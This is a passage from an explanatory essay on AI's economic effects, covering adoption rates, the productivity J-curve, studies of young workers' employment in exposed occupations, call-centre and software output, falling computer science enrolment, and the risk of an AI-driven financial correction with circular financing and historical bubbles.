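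Jones has spent much of his career studying the 2 per cent line, but he doesn't treat it as a law. He expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years, though not necessarily in the next five. Acemoglu also accepts that automation could bring huge gains, but told Fortune that "we really, really need something close to AGI for that". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Acemoglu doubts that it is close, because current models miss social cues and fail to make connections between fields. His point about connections now looks weaker, since OpenAI's unit distance proof connected number theory with geometry.

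Bottlenecks slow AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones notes that someone who wants to break a chain has to damage only one link. A system that is very good at software but useless at plumbing might barely raise growth, yet it could still help a criminal attack a bank.

### AI as normal technology

A 19 per cent gain would add 3.5 per cent a year to output if it arrived over five years, but only 0.6 per cent a year over thirty. So the speed of adoption matters about as much as the size of the eventual gain.

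The best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society as electricity and the internet did, over decades, with people and institutions in control of how they use it. A technology can be normal in this sense and still be important, as electricity and the internet are.

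Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Each stage has its own limits. Researchers may invent a better method in months, but turning it into a product takes longer, because a method that usually works isn't reliable enough for many jobs. Developers of self-driving cars had impressive prototypes many years before they could offer rides to the public. They had to collect experience on real roads, and doing so faster would have put people in danger.

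Users then have their own reasons to go slowly. One of the essay's examples is a program that the company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals that hear of such failures have good reason to test the next product carefully. Organisations also have to change how they work, as factory owners did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors.

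None of this depends on AI being merely statistics. Even if a machine truly understood medicine, a hospital would still need to test it, decide who was liable for its mistakes, and train staff to work with it. The essay also allows for rapid progress in AI methods.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. Unlike a factory owner switching to electricity, an office worker needs only a web browser to start using a chatbot.

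Their more important objection is that AI might become much more powerful without first spreading widely. If it can automate AI research, its developers can use it themselves without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Very capable agents could then do much of the slow work of diffusion, such as connecting old databases and rewriting procedures. New firms designed around AI could also take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

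This is a good reply about the speed of AI research, where METR's study of Anthropic found signs of acceleration, but it is less convincing about the rest of the economy. An agent can rewrite a hospital's procedures overnight, but it can't make the nurses trust them or shorten a five-year study of whether patients live longer. New firms also need licences and customers, and laws that require a person to approve certain decisions would apply however capable the agent was.

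The two groups later published a joint statement. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until companies build "strong AGI", which they agree wouldn't be a normal technology. Much of their dispute, like Acemoglu's doubts, is therefore about how soon machines will be able to replace almost any worker. People who expect this soon will expect fast growth, while others will expect the economic effects to take decades, as they usually do with new technologies.

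### How quickly people are adopting AI

Individuals have taken up AI unusually fast. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI. By comparison, about 20 per cent of people used a PC three years after the first IBM personal computer, and about 30 per cent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison slightly favours AI, because ChatGPT's users already had computers and internet connections.

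Generative AI was widely used, but only for a small share of working time. Bick and colleagues estimated that people spent under 6 per cent of all working hours using it. In the survey of senior executives that Market Monetarist cites, average use was about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the question asked. That survey found AI in 69 per cent of firms, but the US Census Bureau put the share at about 18 per cent around the end of 2025. One likely reason is that most American firms are tiny, and the Census Bureau counts a corner shop the same as a bank. A firm can also answer yes if one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters.

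Anthropic's data show why the number of users or tasks is a poor measure of AI's economic effect. By late 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of occupations, up from 36 per cent in an earlier report. But a task only had to appear at least 15 times in a million conversations to be counted. Anthropic therefore also estimated how much of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully. For data-entry clerks, Claude covered only two of nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists used Claude for half their tasks, but not for the laboratory work that fills most of their day.

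In the API data, Claude's success rate also fell with the length of the task, from about 60 per cent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 per cent for those that would take five hours or more. It fell much more slowly on the website, where people could correct Claude along the way. This suggests that much of AI's usefulness so far has depended on people supervising it. The results predate the models of 2026, and users chose the tasks, so they don't measure what AI can do today.

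People started using AI quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor's critics had expected, but Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this isn't the same as reorganising work around it. Most of these surveys also measured people typing into chatbots. A company that hands a whole process to AI agents might count as a single user while changing its work far more than a person using a chatbot does.

### The productivity J-curve

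Even at firms that do reorganise, measured productivity may fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The fall comes partly from how statisticians count investment. They record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when its staff spend months cleaning up data, retraining and redesigning procedures, statisticians record the wages but usually not the value of what the staff have made.

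Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million with the same number of employees, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. But the ten employees have produced something worth perhaps $1 million that the figures don't include. The next year they return to their usual work, and the new procedures help the firm produce $11 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, which overstates the improvement as much as the first figure understated it, because some of the increase is a return on the unrecorded investment.

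Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investments for computers and software would have raised the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16 per cent. This large correction relies on share prices to infer the value of investments that nobody measured directly. Some direct evidence on AI comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that American manufacturers tended to become less productive soon after they adopted AI, that productivity fell most at older firms, and that some early adopters later did better.

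The J-curve plausibly explains why a useful technology might not yet show up in national statistics, but people can also use it to excuse a useless one. A firm that spends a year redesigning its business around software that doesn't work will show the same dip in productivity, and its managers can keep promising that gains will follow. To tell the two cases apart, economists have to follow firms after they finish reorganising and compare them with similar firms that never started.

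## What has been measured in work, output and education

Firms that adopt AI usually differed from other firms beforehand, which makes it hard to measure AI's effect by comparing the two groups. Several of the best-known studies of jobs therefore compare occupations. According to the think tank Brookings, researchers combine ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records, then check whether employment trends differ between more and less exposed occupations. An occupation is exposed if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it.

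### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

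0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Of every 100 young employees in November 2022, 57 worked in the more exposed occupations and 43 in others. By June 2026 the 57 had fallen to about 51 and the 43 had risen to 47, so the total fell only from 100 to 98. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so the 19 per cent is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment at these firms, for all ages, grew by 6 per cent.

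Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, although a drop in demand for accounting or programming should have affected experienced accountants and programmers too. Employment of young people also fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to hand over tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly used it to help with their own work. One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, better than it replaces knowledge gained through practice.

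The main weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed group, but in the survey the difference was 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to ADP, though its size may be.

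### Interest rates and over-hiring

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think it is a mistake to blame AI for the gap. One rival explanation is rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and took them from near zero to above 5 per cent by mid-2023.

Higher interest rates can hurt beginners in particular, because training them is an investment. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $50,000 more than they produce in the first year, then brings in $18,000 more than they cost in each of the next three. If the firm discounts future income at 1 per cent a year, those later gains are worth about $52,900 today, so the trainee is worth hiring. At 6 per cent, the gains are worth about $48,100, which is less than the initial loss. An experienced worker who brings in more than they cost from the first month is worth hiring at either rate.

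Many firms, especially in technology, hired too many people during the pandemic, which could produce the same age pattern even without AI. If a firm stops hiring in order to shrink without dismissing anyone, its youngest group will shrink first. About a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds will turn 26 within a year, and in jobs that require a degree, there is hardly anyone younger to replace them. Workers also age out of the 41-to-49 group, but the firm's 40-year-olds replace them.

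Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind that of the least exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026, after they adjusted for other differences between occupations. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Range |
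|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if rates caused it.

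Over-hiring has a similar problem as an explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by late 2022, could be the end of the hiring boom. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below where they started relative to the others. Leaving out technology firms didn't change the pattern much.

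Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Young graduates might be struggling for another reason, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But AI may also threaten the kind of work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers also say that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

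AI seems likely to explain some of the gap, particularly the part that opened after 2024. But 19 per cent is too high an estimate of AI's effect on young American workers as a whole, unless the national survey is badly wrong.

### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures for 21- to 29-year-olds. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires in this age group fell 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations.

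But people were also leaving those jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the least exposed. If an occupation with 100,000 young employees used to gain and lose 30,000 a year, then after falls of 28 and 23 per cent it would gain 21,600 and lose 23,100. It would shrink by only 1.5 per cent a year, but graduates looking for a first job would find 28 per cent fewer openings.

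The cause could also run the other way, since a firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to fill. In a second comparison, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that said they used AI intensively and other firms. This comparison reflects employers' use of AI more closely than an exposure rating does, but it relies on firms' own descriptions of that use, and total employment can stay the same even if firms employ fewer younger staff and more older staff.

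In Canada the evidence points the other way, at least at first sight. MoneySense summed up a November 2026 Statistics Canada study in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the job was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote it, warned that they couldn't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

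A general slump in hiring could hide a modest effect of AI or produce a false one. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while people in both groups of occupations lost or left jobs at similar rates. But it measured the change since 2019, so some of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

The American, French and Canadian studies disagree more about young people's employment than about total employment, and none of them found mass unemployment. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the overall effect as uncertain. It also notes that companies sometimes use AI to justify layoffs they would have made anyway, so counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor way to measure AI's effect on employment.

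### Call centres

Studying a single industry is useful because we know roughly what the software does there. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the most recent eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work, but since ChatGPT appeared it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

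Industry figures from the Philippines, one of the largest providers of call-centre services, seem to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4 per cent, bringing their workforce to 1.68 million.

Both sources could be right, because if companies in rich countries close call centres and move part of the work to Manila, employment can grow in the Philippines while the world total falls. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, thinks AI is expanding offshore call-centre work. AI can make an agent in another country more useful by suggesting answers in fluent English. The two sources also count different people. The Philippine total includes staff who process invoices or insurance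 claims, while Revelio Labs builds its data largely from online professional profiles and job advertisements, so it may miss many workers without a profile.

Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI. If software lets each agent resolve 15 per cent more problems, 13 per cent fewer agents can handle the same number of calls, and employment grows only if calls increase by more than 15 per cent. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, who wrote the Straits Times article, accepts that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The Philippine industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this was partly because the old target was too ambitious, and that American proposals to discourage companies from sending work abroad may also be holding back expansion.

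Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. About one in nine moved into better-paid jobs in technical support, software or similar fields.

### From code to finished software

We should expect AI to increase output most in programming, because models are good at it and a computer can check much of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Developers propose changes to a program through pull requests, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

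That is impressive, but managers had told people to double the number of changes, and one way to do that is to split a large change into two small ones. The steady share of undone changes is some evidence that quality held up, though it reflects only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Doubling the changes at a constant error rate also doubles the number of errors and the amount of code that colleagues have to review. With a single company, it is also hard to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the managers' order.

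Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows that these numbers needn't conflict. Suppose writing code takes a share *c* of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

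1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *c* is about 0.36. If developers spent a little over a third of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing, nearly tripling their coding speed would produce only 30 per cent more releases. Even instantaneous coding would produce only 56 per cent more.

The real process is messier, since some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed, in which case coding became less than 2.8 times as productive. A release can also contain more than it used to. Still, the bottleneck argument applies here within a single occupation, which is why a programmer can truthfully report that the job has changed drastically while the company's customers notice little difference.

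Downloads responded weakly, which suggests a further limit. People have only so much time to try new software, and a program that nobody uses adds almost nothing to the economy. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since they take time to build up and leave out programs that a company writes for its own use. But showing that AI doubled output, and not only the amount of code, requires evidence of what happened at each later step. Agents that can also test and review code could narrow the gap between code and output if people trust them to do it.

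### National productivity

The growth of labour productivity is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours worked. Brynjolfsson estimated in early 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous ten years. Revised figures had shown that employers added far fewer jobs than statisticians first thought, while output had kept growing. He took this as a sign that firms were starting to get a return on the hidden investments that the J-curve describes.

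Slok disagreed, arguing at about the same time that AI was not yet visible in national figures for employment, productivity or inflation. The dispute is mostly about how much AI contributed to the 2.7 per cent rise in productivity.

An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth is a lot for AI to have added in one year. Suppose the share of working hours spent using AI rose by 2 points during 2025, and people produced 30 per cent more in each of those hours. That would add 0.6 per cent to output, less than half of the extra growth. The rest could come from larger gains per hour or from companies automating whole processes, but it could also have other causes. When firms stop hiring beginners, average output per hour rises because the remaining workers are more experienced. Building data centres also adds to measured output, whether or not using them makes anyone more productive.

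One good year is also weak evidence of a new trend. American productivity jumped in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, where output per hour is low, and it fell in 2022. AI had little to do with either change. Quarterly figures vary even more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported that productivity fell in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third. If AI did cause all the extra growth in 2025, the gain in that one year would be about twice what Acemoglu forecast for a decade, although he forecast total factor productivity, which isn't quite the same measure.

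Firms' own reports suggest that the gains are real but still limited. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees early in the year. Two thirds used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those said it had already made them more productive. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 38 per cent of firms, was not finding enough uses for it. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment. Managers may misjudge their firms' current productivity, and their forecasts may be even less reliable.

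Comparing industries would give better evidence. If AI is raising productivity growth, the increase should be largest in industries that use AI heavily, such as software and finance, and smallest in those that use it little, such as construction. If the increase is about equal everywhere, Slok's doubts will look well founded.

### Computer science degrees

Student enrolment has changed faster than the national figures. In autumn 2026, American computer and information science programmes had over 12 per cent fewer undergraduates than a year earlier, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by 18 per cent and graduate enrolment by 27 per cent. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so the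 decline wasn't part of a general move away from university.

A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, so they choose a subject by guessing what the job market will be like then. They may base that guess on news stories, older friends who can't find work and what AI companies say about their own products. Falling enrolment is therefore evidence of what people expect AI to do. Enrolment would have fallen even if the expectation were wrong, as long as enough students believed it.

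Such guesses have been wrong before. After technology shares crashed in 2000, the number of new computer science students in the United States fell by about half over several years, partly because people thought the jobs were gone or would move to India. Students who chose the subject anyway graduated into a long boom. If young people overreact again, companies could be short of programmers in 2030. But avoiding the field could also turn out to be right this time, because AI can now write code, which no machine could do in 2000.

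The fall probably has other causes besides AI. American graduate programmes in computing rely heavily on foreign students, who may have stayed away because of visa rules. Other students may have switched to subjects such as data science, which can be counted separately in the statistics. Universities have to respond whatever the reason, and a department that cuts teaching posts can't quickly restore them if students come back.

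### How far the effects are from drastic

None of these effects comes near the threshold for growth. Even if productivity kept growing at 2.7 per cent a year, output per hour would take 26 years to double, whereas growth of 20 per cent a year would double output in under four years.

The threshold for jobs was a loss of 10 percentage points of all employment within a decade. In the ADP data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of employees, and 57 per cent of them worked in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be at most 1.2 per cent of all employment in three and a half years, or 3 to 4 per cent in a decade at the same rate. Losses below the threshold could still do a great deal of harm. The entire Philippine outsourcing industry employs only about 4 per cent of the country's workers, so its disappearance would not meet the threshold.

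The threshold for incomes was a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of output that goes to wages and benefits. For that to happen within a decade, pay would have to grow nearly 2 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. None of these studies shows such a gap, and in the ADP data, base pay changed hardly any more in exposed occupations than in others.

Entry-level hiring comes closest to the last threshold, at which an institution no longer works as it did. Firms have traditionally paid beginners to do simple work while they learned to do harder work. In France, permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations have fallen to 72 per cent of their 2022 level, so that arrangement has shrunk but survives. If it keeps shrinking, the damage will appear years later, when firms can't find enough people with ten years' experience because they hired too few beginners.

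## Whether AI could cause a financial correction

Share prices can change in an afternoon because they depend on what investors expect, whereas hiring and output have changed gradually since 2022. A stock market correction usually means a fall of 10 per cent from a recent peak, and by that definition American shares have already had one. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October 2026 and was nearly 12 per cent below it on 5 November. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, entered a correction on 20 November, when it fell 3.6 per cent. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes investors trying to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked.

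By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered to 5.3 per cent below its record, but the chipmaker Nvidia was still about 34 per cent below its own, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports. AI shares fell sharply again three days later. AI was only one cause, since investors were also reacting to higher interest rates and to elections that made limits on data-centre construction more likely. Central banks worry about a larger fall that would bankrupt companies and hurt their lenders.

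### How prices magnify expectations

Suppose a company will make a profit next year, the profit will then grow at a rate *g* every year, and investors want a yearly return of *r*. A profit that arrives in *t* years is worth less today, because investors divide it by (1 + *r*)ᵗ. If *r* is larger than *g*, the value of all future profits adds up to

value = profit / (*r* − *g*)

The table applies this to a company with a profit of $1 billion next year. Investors want a return of 8 per cent unless otherwise noted.

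| What changes | Value before | Value after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth drops from 5 to 4 per cent | $33.3 billion | $25.0 billion | 25% |
| Investors want 9 per cent instead of 8, with growth at 5 | $33.3 billion | $25.0 billion | 25% |
| Expected growth drops from 1 per cent to zero | $14.3 billion | $12.5 billion | 12.5% |
| With growth at 5 per cent, all the profits arrive five years late | $33.3 billion | $22.7 billion | 32% |

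If growth falls by one percentage point, the fast-growing company loses twice as large a share of its value as the slow-growing one. In the first row, about three quarters of the original value came from profits more than ten years away, which nobody can forecast well. Real companies don't grow at 5 per cent for ever, so analysts usually assume a few years of rapid growth followed by slower growth. Their estimates are still sensitive to the growth rate because they also depend on distant profits.

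The second row matters because interest rates have been rising. When safe government bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that higher bond yields could lower the value of AI companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI companies' demand for capital may itself be pushing up interest rates around the world.

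In the last row, the technology does everything its investors hoped for, but later than they expected. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, shareholders could lose a third of their money even if they correctly predicted what AI will eventually do.

### When success destroys value

AI could also cause losses by working well, because it would reduce the profits of firms whose products it replaces. In May 2023 Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Its shares fell by nearly half in a day.

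The same formula shows how this can happen before profits fall. Suppose a call-centre company makes a profit of $100 million, and investors expect that profit to grow by 2 per cent a year. If they want an annual return of 8 per cent, the company is worth $1.67 billion. If they start to expect its profit to shrink by 5 per cent a year instead, its value falls by 54 per cent to $769 million, even if it has not yet lost a client.

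Skills can lose value in the same way. A translator may have a mortgage that she can repay only if her income doesn't fall. If AI cuts the pay of many people like her, their banks will lose money even if they have never lent to an AI company.

Companies that build successful AI may still disappoint their investors. The price of a given result from AI has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a developer that keeps selling the same thing must sell about 13 times as much each year to earn the same revenue. If competition keeps prices close to costs, customers will get most of the benefit. AI could then raise output across the economy and still be a poor investment for the people who paid for the data centres.

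### The money at stake

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. These four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

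If the equipment lasts six years and investors want an 8 per cent annual return, one year of this spending, $740 billion, must bring in roughly $160 billion a year over that time, after running costs. If the companies kept spending that much every year, the required amount would build up to about $960 billion a year. The true requirement is probably lower, because buildings last longer than six years and some of the money supports older businesses such as online shopping.

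OpenAI's revenue is small by comparison. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's fourth-quarter target. The Next Web reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

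Companies increasingly borrow to pay for this. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. An off-balance-sheet commitment can arise when a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees the loan. The hyperscaler may not count the loan as its own debt, but it may have to pay if the project fails.

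### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a supplier helps to pay for its customer's purchases. An invented example shows the steps.

1. A cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer agrees to rent $15 billion of computing power from the cloud company over five years.
3. The cloud company tells its investors about the $15 billion of future sales, which makes it easier to borrow money for a new data centre.
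4. The developer pays the first $10 billion of rent with the cloud company's own money, and has to get the other $5 billion from customers or new investors.

Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, as when carmakers lend people the money to buy their cars. Everyone can gain if the developer attracts enough customers. But if it doesn't, the cloud company loses the promised rent just as its shares in the developer lose value, and it must still repay what it borrowed for a data centre that is now partly empty.

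The IMF examined 14 circular AI deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu report that AI firms raised about $300 billion by selling shares and $650 billion by borrowing, and in return promised their backers $1.4 trillion of future business. Even if the firms spent all $950 billion on keeping those promises, they would need another $450 billion. Stan (2026) adds in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that a handful of firms account for most of the financing and the promises, so trouble at one could affect several suppliers.

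Circular deals also make orders a weaker sign of demand. An order that a bank pays for out of its own profits shows that the bank finds AI useful, but one that the supplier has funded shows mainly that the supplier expects someone to find it useful later.

### From shareholders to lenders

Debt makes losses larger for shareholders and can pass them on to lenders. If a company worth $100 billion owes $60 billion, its shares are worth $40 billion. If the company's value falls by 25 per cent, its shares are worth $15 billion, and shareholders lose 62.5 per cent. If its value falls by more than 40 per cent, it can't repay its lenders in full.

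CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out computing power, shows how nervous lenders already are. By 5 November its share price had at least halved in a month. The Straits Times also reports that the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default had reached a record 12.7 per cent of the amount insured. If lenders expected to recover 40 per cent after a default, that cost would imply roughly a one in five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

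Losses can spread to markets unrelated to AI. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of AI shares and borrowed half of the money to buy them. If the shares fall 25 per cent, the fund has $75 million of shares, $50 million of debt and $25 million of its own money. To get back to borrowing half, it would have to sell $25 million of shares and use the money to repay debt. Selling AI shares would push their price down further, so the fund may sell government bonds instead, and then governments have to pay more to borrow.

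The Bank of England's November 2026 report describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and stress in one area as increasingly likely to spread. Some hedge funds had already amplified recent market falls by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. The Bank's earlier *Financial Stability Report* (2025) estimated that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies building it.

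The IMF lists an AI-driven correction as one of three main risks to financial markets, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. In its test of a severe global downturn, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would fall below the required level of capital, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. This suggests that a large AI crash would hit a banking system with weaknesses, although the test wasn't specifically about AI.

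Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have recently talked more about an overheating economy than about a crash. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026), Austan Goolsbee warns that building data centres could cause overheating, and Philip Jefferson says the construction is adding to inflation. Inflation can make a crash worse, because central banks usually respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, which is harder to do when prices are already rising quickly.

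A crash would also affect shareholders who never borrowed. The Nasdaq's companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week to 20 November, although prices have since partly recovered. If shareholders cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, a lasting loss of that size would reduce spending by $120 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. That alone wouldn't cause a deep recession, but the damage would be more serious if companies stopped building data centres at the same time.

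### Railways, the dot-com crash and 3D printers

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. At the peak, railway construction took up around 7 per cent of national income. By comparison, the four cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, and some of that money goes abroad. Many British investors lost their savings, but the railways kept operating, and the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850.

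The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, briefly became the world's most valuable company in 2000. Its yearly sales have since tripled, but its share price didn't pass its 2000 peak until December 2025. People who bought at the peak were right about the internet and Cisco's growth, but still waited 25 years to get their money back, not counting inflation or dividends.

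Circular financing played a part then too. The equipment maker Lucent lent customers money to buy its products and lost heavily when some of those customers failed. The fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies had laid stayed in the ground, and later owners could use them cheaply.

An AI crash might leave less behind than a railway or telecom crash. Rails and cables last for decades, while a new generation of chips can make the old one uneconomic within several years. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, and anyone with a trained model could keep running it.

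These two episodes are also easy to choose with hindsight because the technologies succeeded. Around 2013, investors expected 3D printers to become common in homes. Shares in 3D Systems, a leading maker, then fell about 90 per cent in two years, and most homes still don't have one. A crash can happen whether or not a technology goes on to change society much, so we need other evidence to judge whether AI will.

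### Whether demand justifies the spending

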